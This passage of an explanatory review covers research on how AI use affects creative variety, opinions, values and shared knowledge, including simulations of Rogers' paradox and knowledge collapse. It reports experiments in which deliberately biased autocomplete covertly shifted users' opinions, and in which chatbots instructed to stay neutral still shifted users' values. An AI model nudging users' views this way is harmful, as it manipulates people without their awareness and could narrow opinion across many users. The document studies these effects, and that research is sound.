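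| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as potential as a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity are small, but they amount to 11% and 9% of the range of scores among people who wrote alone, which was only 8.1 points. The stories also moved about 4 points closer to the AI's ideas. Even stories by people who wrote alone scored 83 for similarity to an AI idea the writers had never seen. Scores on such measures are evidently high for any two texts on the same topic, so the 0.95 for rewritten texts is less reassuring than it seems.

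Less creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. Doshi and Hauser had first tested every writer's creativity by asking for ten words that were as different from one another as possible. With AI ideas, low scorers' stories became up to 10.7% more novel, while high scorers gained hardly anything. Each weaker writer therefore has a good reason to use AI, even though the stories as a whole become less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each individual leave the group worse off.

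Most later experiments had similar results. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Most of the studies used a program to measure similarity of meaning, and some asked human experts to judge variety. On average, people who used AI produced work that was more similar to other people's. The conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the typical AI-assisted work is closer to other people's than 63% of unassisted works are. The effect is small, but it remained when the researchers varied the analysis, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) didn't explain it.

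The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. One explanation is that a defined problem has a few obvious solutions, which a model suggests to everyone. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. A model can fixate many more people than a teacher who shows an example to one class, because it can give much the same example to a large part of its users at once.

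Real-world comparisons, such as those of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, also showed slightly less variety. According to Dolan, that result rests on only a few studies, and the analysis covers mostly text. Despite its title, the analysis measures what people produced, and part of a finished work may come directly from the model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, describes the support from controlled studies as "partial".

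### Opinions and values

An AI's writing suggestions can change the opinions people report, even when they don't accept any of the suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about public issues. As some of them typed, a program suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured one side. In the first experiment, which was about standardised testing in schools, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

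In the second experiment, the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they could track how each person's views changed. Opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking again shifted towards the AI's position, while those of the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most thought the AI was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

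Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. The experiments support part of this concern, but the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided and measured only short-term effects. The half-point shift is also an average. Opinions seem likely to narrow somewhat, since people who already agree with the AI have little room to move closer to it. But if two popular models leaned in opposite directions, their users' opinions could move apart.

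*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested models without a side to promote. The researchers had 200 Americans advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Each participant handled three dilemmas and after each one rated, from 1 to 6, how closely they resembled various descriptions of people. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight participants gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

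Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The measure of the effect was

(change in the chatbot group) − (change in the reading group)

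so anything that the dilemmas and questionnaires did to everybody cancelled out. Immediately after the conversations, priorities had shifted towards personal goals by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Participants mainly gave more weight to success and status. They did not report caring much less about others.

The shift relative to the reading group was close to zero by the end of the next task, in which participants took about six minutes to read a third dilemma, write advice without AI and rate their values again. The new dilemma may have redirected their attention, so the study doesn't show how long the shift would have lasted without one. The shift could still matter to someone who makes a decision right after the conversation. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed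 to the shift.

The participants' values shifted in the same direction, but their rankings of those values did not become more alike. Right after the conversations, the rankings had become slightly more varied relative to the reading group's (p = 0.037), and by the end there was no detectable difference. Participants did become more similar in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but only at the end, when the shift had faded. This is hard to interpret. A study with 50 people per group could also easily miss a small convergence in the rankings.

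Rahman and colleagues also compared each person's advice with two sets of messages from the same model about the same dilemma, one from that person's own conversation and one from somebody else's. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its words with the person's own conversation. The longest shared sequence averaged about one and a half words, not counting common words such as "the", so people seldom copied whole phrases. Words are similarly borrowed from one message to the next in ordinary chats with ChatGPT. In this study, the borrowing may even have helped to keep people different, because each person borrowed from a different conversation. The researchers found no sign that the advice of people who used the same model became more alike.

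### What people keep when the AI is gone

Evidence about lasting changes in concepts is scarce, and the few relevant results are mixed. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that homogenisation carried over into new creative tasks after people had used AI, but they call this evidence preliminary. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical task. A fictitious AI gave them advice with a consistent error, and they kept making the same kind of error when they worked without the AI. If thousands of trainees learned from such a system, they could all learn the same wrong boundary between two categories.

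Other experiments show that people retain things from an AI. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence remained closer to their AI's when they worked alone again, and in Brinkmann and colleagues' network game, people passed a machine's strategy down through several generations. But a level of confidence, a strategy and a systematic error are simpler than a way of organising a subject. People may also retain less when a model does much of a task for them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less than those who used other sources. Someone who hardly remembers an essay is unlikely to have adopted its concepts.

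A direct test would measure how people group things before and after they use AI. Researchers could ask participants to judge how similar wolves, dogs, foxes and livestock are, then assign the participants to use one shared model, several different models or no AI during a month of reading and writing about wildlife. Some weeks later, participants would judge the animals again without help, and the researchers would correlate the similarity judgments of every pair of participants. If the correlations rose most among people who had shared a model, that would be evidence that the model had made their concepts more alike. An equal rise in all three groups would be better explained by the reading itself.

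### What could keep people different

*Creativity beyond the isolated mind* argues that AI's effect on variety depends on the user's expertise, the task and how much the user relies on the system's output. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the more creative writers wrote well with or without AI, and in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, many participants wrote most of their essays themselves.

Personalised models could even push people apart. Suppose two users stand at 40 and 50 on a 100-point scale of opinion. A shared model at 60 that pulls each of them a tenth of the way would move them to 42 and 51, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 9. Personalised models that pulled the first user a tenth of the way towards 20 and the second a tenth of the way towards 70 would move them to 38 and 52, widening the gap to 14. Agreeable models might have a similar effect by making each user more certain of their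 own first guess, as in Batista and Griffiths' analysis.

Personalisation might also vary the style of models' answers without varying the ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite research suggesting that efforts to make models' answers more diverse mostly change surface features of the text. If a model imitated each user's style but suggested the same solutions to everyone, its users would sound different but propose the same things, and researchers who studied only style would miss the convergence.

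Some developers address their models' influence on users' views in the documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. The company wants Claude to help people reason well and weigh evidence for themselves, and it names the homogenisation of views as an outcome to avoid. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users.

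Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that such instructions may not be enough. The researchers told their models not to recommend anything or promote any values, yet all three briefly shifted people's priorities in the same direction. The models also gave different participants very similar replies about the same dilemma. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time could find each reply balanced and still miss that thousands of people are receiving the same considerations with the same emphasis. A developer would have to compare replies across users to detect this.

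## A simulated society that learns from an AI trained on it

People who learn from AI models also write much of the text that later models learn from, so an outdated idea can circulate between people and models. Nobody has followed this loop in a real society long enough to know its eventual effects, so researchers have simulated it, starting from a puzzle about copying that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

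### Rogers' paradox

Copying is cheaper than finding things out, so a population that can copy ought to do better than one that can't. Rogers showed that it may end up no better off. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, sets out a simple version. In each generation, the best behaviour changes with probability u. People who find out the current best behaviour for themselves pay a cost c and are always right. People who copy a random member of the previous generation pay nothing, but they are right only if that person was right and the world hasn't changed since. If a share h of the population finds things out, the chance a that a copier is right settles at the value that satisfies

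a = (1 − u) × [h + (1 − h) × a]

where the part in brackets is the share of the previous generation that was right.

Suppose that fishing crews choose a bay each season, and the best bay changes in 5% of seasons. A full catch is worth 1, and scouting for the best bay reduces that value by 0.3, so a crew ends up with 0.70 whenever it scouts.

| Crews that scout | Chance that a copier is right | Average payoff |
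|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% (for the first copier) | 0.70 |
| 40% | 88% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 79% | 0.77 |
| 12% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.50 |

The first crew to copy gets 0.95 on average, so others follow. The crews as a group do best when about 40% of them scout, but each scout could then still gain by switching to copying. Copying stops spreading when only 12% scout, because scouts and copiers then both get 0.70 on average, exactly what crews got before any of them copied. If even fewer scouted, scouts would do better than copiers, and some crews would go back to scouting.

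### An AI that knows what the average person knows

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to this kind of population. The simulation has 1,000 people and runs for 200,000 steps. At each step there is a 1% chance that the best behaviour changes, which leaves everybody out of date until they learn the new one. A person who learns alone succeeds 66% of the time, and a 5% penalty lowers this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. People who are up to date survive to the next step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Newcomers replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning, so ways of learning that keep people up to date become more common.

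The "collective world model" is the share of people whose behaviour suits the current state of the world. It involves no concepts or similarity judgments, so it is less related to representational alignment than its name suggests. If everybody learns alone, this share settles at 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93).

The AI's knowledge was also a single number, its chance of giving the right answer, which the researchers set after every step to the share of people who were up to date. Asking the AI carried no penalty. With this AI available, the collective world model still settled at 0.58, even when the researchers made copying other people less reliable than asking the AI or gave it a larger penalty.

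This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because an AI that is right as often as the average person is hardly more useful than a random neighbour. A real model could combine many people's answers and do better than most of them. Le simulated an AI that gives the majority answer, but the paradox remained. People relied on the AI until it was only as good as finding out for themselves. The AI was also slow to reflect changes, because a new fact had to appear more often than the old one in its training text. The share of that text that had to come from people's own discoveries rose from 12% to 32%.

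People's writing and ideas become measurably more alike when they use AI, but the simulation by Collins and colleagues also can't show what people lose as a result. Only one behaviour is right at a time in the simulation, so ideally everybody would do the same thing. When that behaviour changes, everybody is out of date, so nobody already holds an unusual view that has just become correct. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that real societies don't have a single world model and that an average hides whose experience it leaves out.

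### What users, developers and regulators could change

| Change to the simulation | Who could make it | Effect on the collective world model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the AI whenever learning alone is more likely to work | Users, app designers, regulators | None, though people use the AI much less |
| Try the AI's answer and learn alone if it fails | Users, with support from designers and regulators | Better, but less so in a fast-changing world |
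| Update the AI less often | Developers | Little at first, then worse, especially in a fast-changing world |
| Let the AI investigate the world itself | Developers | Much better if this is cheap and reliable; can be worse if the AI is often wrong |

Blocking a poor AI spares individuals some bad answers, but people still switch between the two ways of learning until both work equally well.

Checking answers breaks the paradox. If the AI is right 58% of the time and learning alone works 62.7% of the time, the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or 84%. The AI then learns from a better-informed population and improves too. The simulation assumes that people can tell whether an answer worked and that checking doesn't reduce their payoff. But a patient can't check a plausible diagnosis as easily as a cook can taste soup. Le added a penalty for checking. With the numbers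 from the fishing example, checking raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93 if the penalty is 0.05, but doesn't help if the penalty is 0.21 or more.

The check also has to use information from outside the AI. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people could test their rule only against more examples from the same chatbot, and most never found the right rule. Collins and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an AI's output, but that ability is of little use to people who can't tell when the output is wrong.

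In a population that already checked answers, the researchers found that updating the AI beyond a certain frequency made little difference, so a developer could save money by updating less often. Using a different model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that if an AI that pools people's knowledge updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of environments. It also found that replacing several specialised AIs with a single global one worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world. Neither model provides a general rule for how often to update.

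An AI that investigates for itself can learn things nobody has told it, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. If it investigates often because doing so takes little effort, and its conclusions are often wrong, it misinforms everyone who relies on it without checking.

In another version, each time somebody learns from the AI, their chance of learning successfully on their own falls by a tenth, so after seven times it is less than half of what it was. Even when everybody checked answers, the collective world model settled at a lower level than without this loss of skill. When people could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually switched to that and the collective world model stayed high. A population that had already sunk to the low level recovered after it phased out the AI. The 10% loss is an assumption, and real skills may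 fade more slowly or return with practice.

### Who gains when people's costs differ

Rogers' result that nobody gains requires that finding things out lower everyone's payoff by the same amount. Le also simulated a population in which this reduction was spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with AI writing 30% of the training text directly. The average payoff settled at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. The gains went to people for whom the reduction was large, such as someone with a legal question who can't afford a lawyer.

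Even then, some people have to keep finding things out, and more have to as AI writes more of the text it learns from. In the fishing example, 12% of people are enough if people write all of that text, but about 25% are needed if AI writes half of it.

People can also end up worse off than without AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin analyse a game in which people collaborate on tasks and either do the work themselves or delegate it to an AI, which performs worse as more people use it. They prove that any stable mixture of workers and delegators has lower average welfare than there would be without AI. Both groups earn the same in such a mixture, so the people who still do the work are worse off too. The scouts in the fishing example can't lose out this way, because their payoff doesn't depend on what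 other crews do.

### The study behind the headlines

In October 2026, headlines warned of "knowledge collapse", a lasting fall in the range of things that people know. One was *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026). The headlines were based on a study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures the variety of claims in AI answers but doesn't simulate or observe a society.

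The researchers put 200 requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of claims that fall into each group. Four groups of equal size give a diversity of 4. If one group contains 85% of the claims and the other three 5% each, diversity is only 1.8.

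Every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621 and Google scored 3,110, so GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse than Google. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse Google was than GPT-5. NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* repeats the mistake.

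The headlines also left out that diversity had risen over three years in every model family except Qwen. Models gave more diverse answers when they could use search results, and larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, answers on country-specific topics reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one. The comparison with Google assumes that people read many of the search results, and it measures the variety of claims but not their accuracy.

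NDTV describes a feared loop in which new models learn from the uniform text of old ones and become narrower with each generation. Wright and colleagues didn't test this, but Le did with small language models. A simple model lost four-fifths of its rare words in 12 generations when each generation was trained only on the previous one's text, but adding even 10% human text halted the decline. Le also trained a chain of models on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In each generation, 40% of the people moved and 30% of the training text was fresh. When each model built on the previous one's weights, it gave an outdated city for 21% of the people. Models trained entirely on fresh text did this for at most 3%.

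### How knowledge could collapse completely

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how a society could lose its shared knowledge even though its AI gives excellent advice. A doctor, for example, needs both general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about the patient, and in the paper's model the specific knowledge is worthless without the general knowledge. Studying a case helps the doctor treat that patient and also adds to the general knowledge that the whole profession uses. An AI that gives good advice about each patient removes much of the doctor's reason to study, so the profession learns less.

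The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + new contributions) + drift

where drift is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. With a drift of 0.5 and contributions of 1, a stock of 1 stays at 1. If AI halves the contributions, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period. If contributions then stayed the same, it would level off at 0.78. But studying a patient is less useful to a doctor with less general knowledge, so contributions keep falling.

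Whether the stock of general knowledge, X, can fall to zero depends on how strongly people react to a lower reward for effort. When X is close to zero, the reward is proportional to √X, while the effort needed to keep X from shrinking is proportional to X². If effort changes by ε% for every 1% change in its reward, people supply effort in proportion to X^(ε/2), which is too little when ε is above 4. A society that starts with too little general knowledge then loses all of it, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes a collapse from any starting point. When ε is below 4, neither collapse happens, but a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy the loss outweighs the benefit of better advice.

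An ε of 4 is extreme, since halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep effort from falling so sharply. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people would change its results on stability.

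The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI produce some, the stock of general knowledge no longer fell to zero, but their other conclusions held as long as AI couldn't fully replace human effort. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the policy they derive is a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. In medicine, such a cap would mean deliberately giving patients worse advice, which would be hard to justify without good evidence that ε is high there.

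### How to test the simulations

Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing that activity has declined on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. This is evidence that people contribute less when they can ask an AI, but it doesn't show how much knowledge is lost, because many of the missing questions may already have had good answers. It would be more informative to measure how long it takes, after a programming tool changes, for a correct public answer to appear and for AI models to stop giving the old one. Le predicts that the most outdated answers will appear in fields that change quickly and rely heavily on copied text.

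To estimate ε, researchers could randomly give professionals more or less accurate AI advice and record how much they study and share.

Researchers could test the loop itself with an experiment like Brinkmann and colleagues', in which several generations of players learned from one another. Players would face a task whose best strategy changes occasionally, and could either give up points to explore or ask an AI trained on the previous generation's answers. If Rogers' paradox holds, scores will rise at first and then fall back to those of groups without an AI. Some groups could also get a way to check the AI's answers for only a few points, which should keep their scores higher. Players could also judge which situations in the game were alike. Researchers could then use RSA to see whether players who share an AI come to organise the task in the same way, which none of these simulations can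 show.
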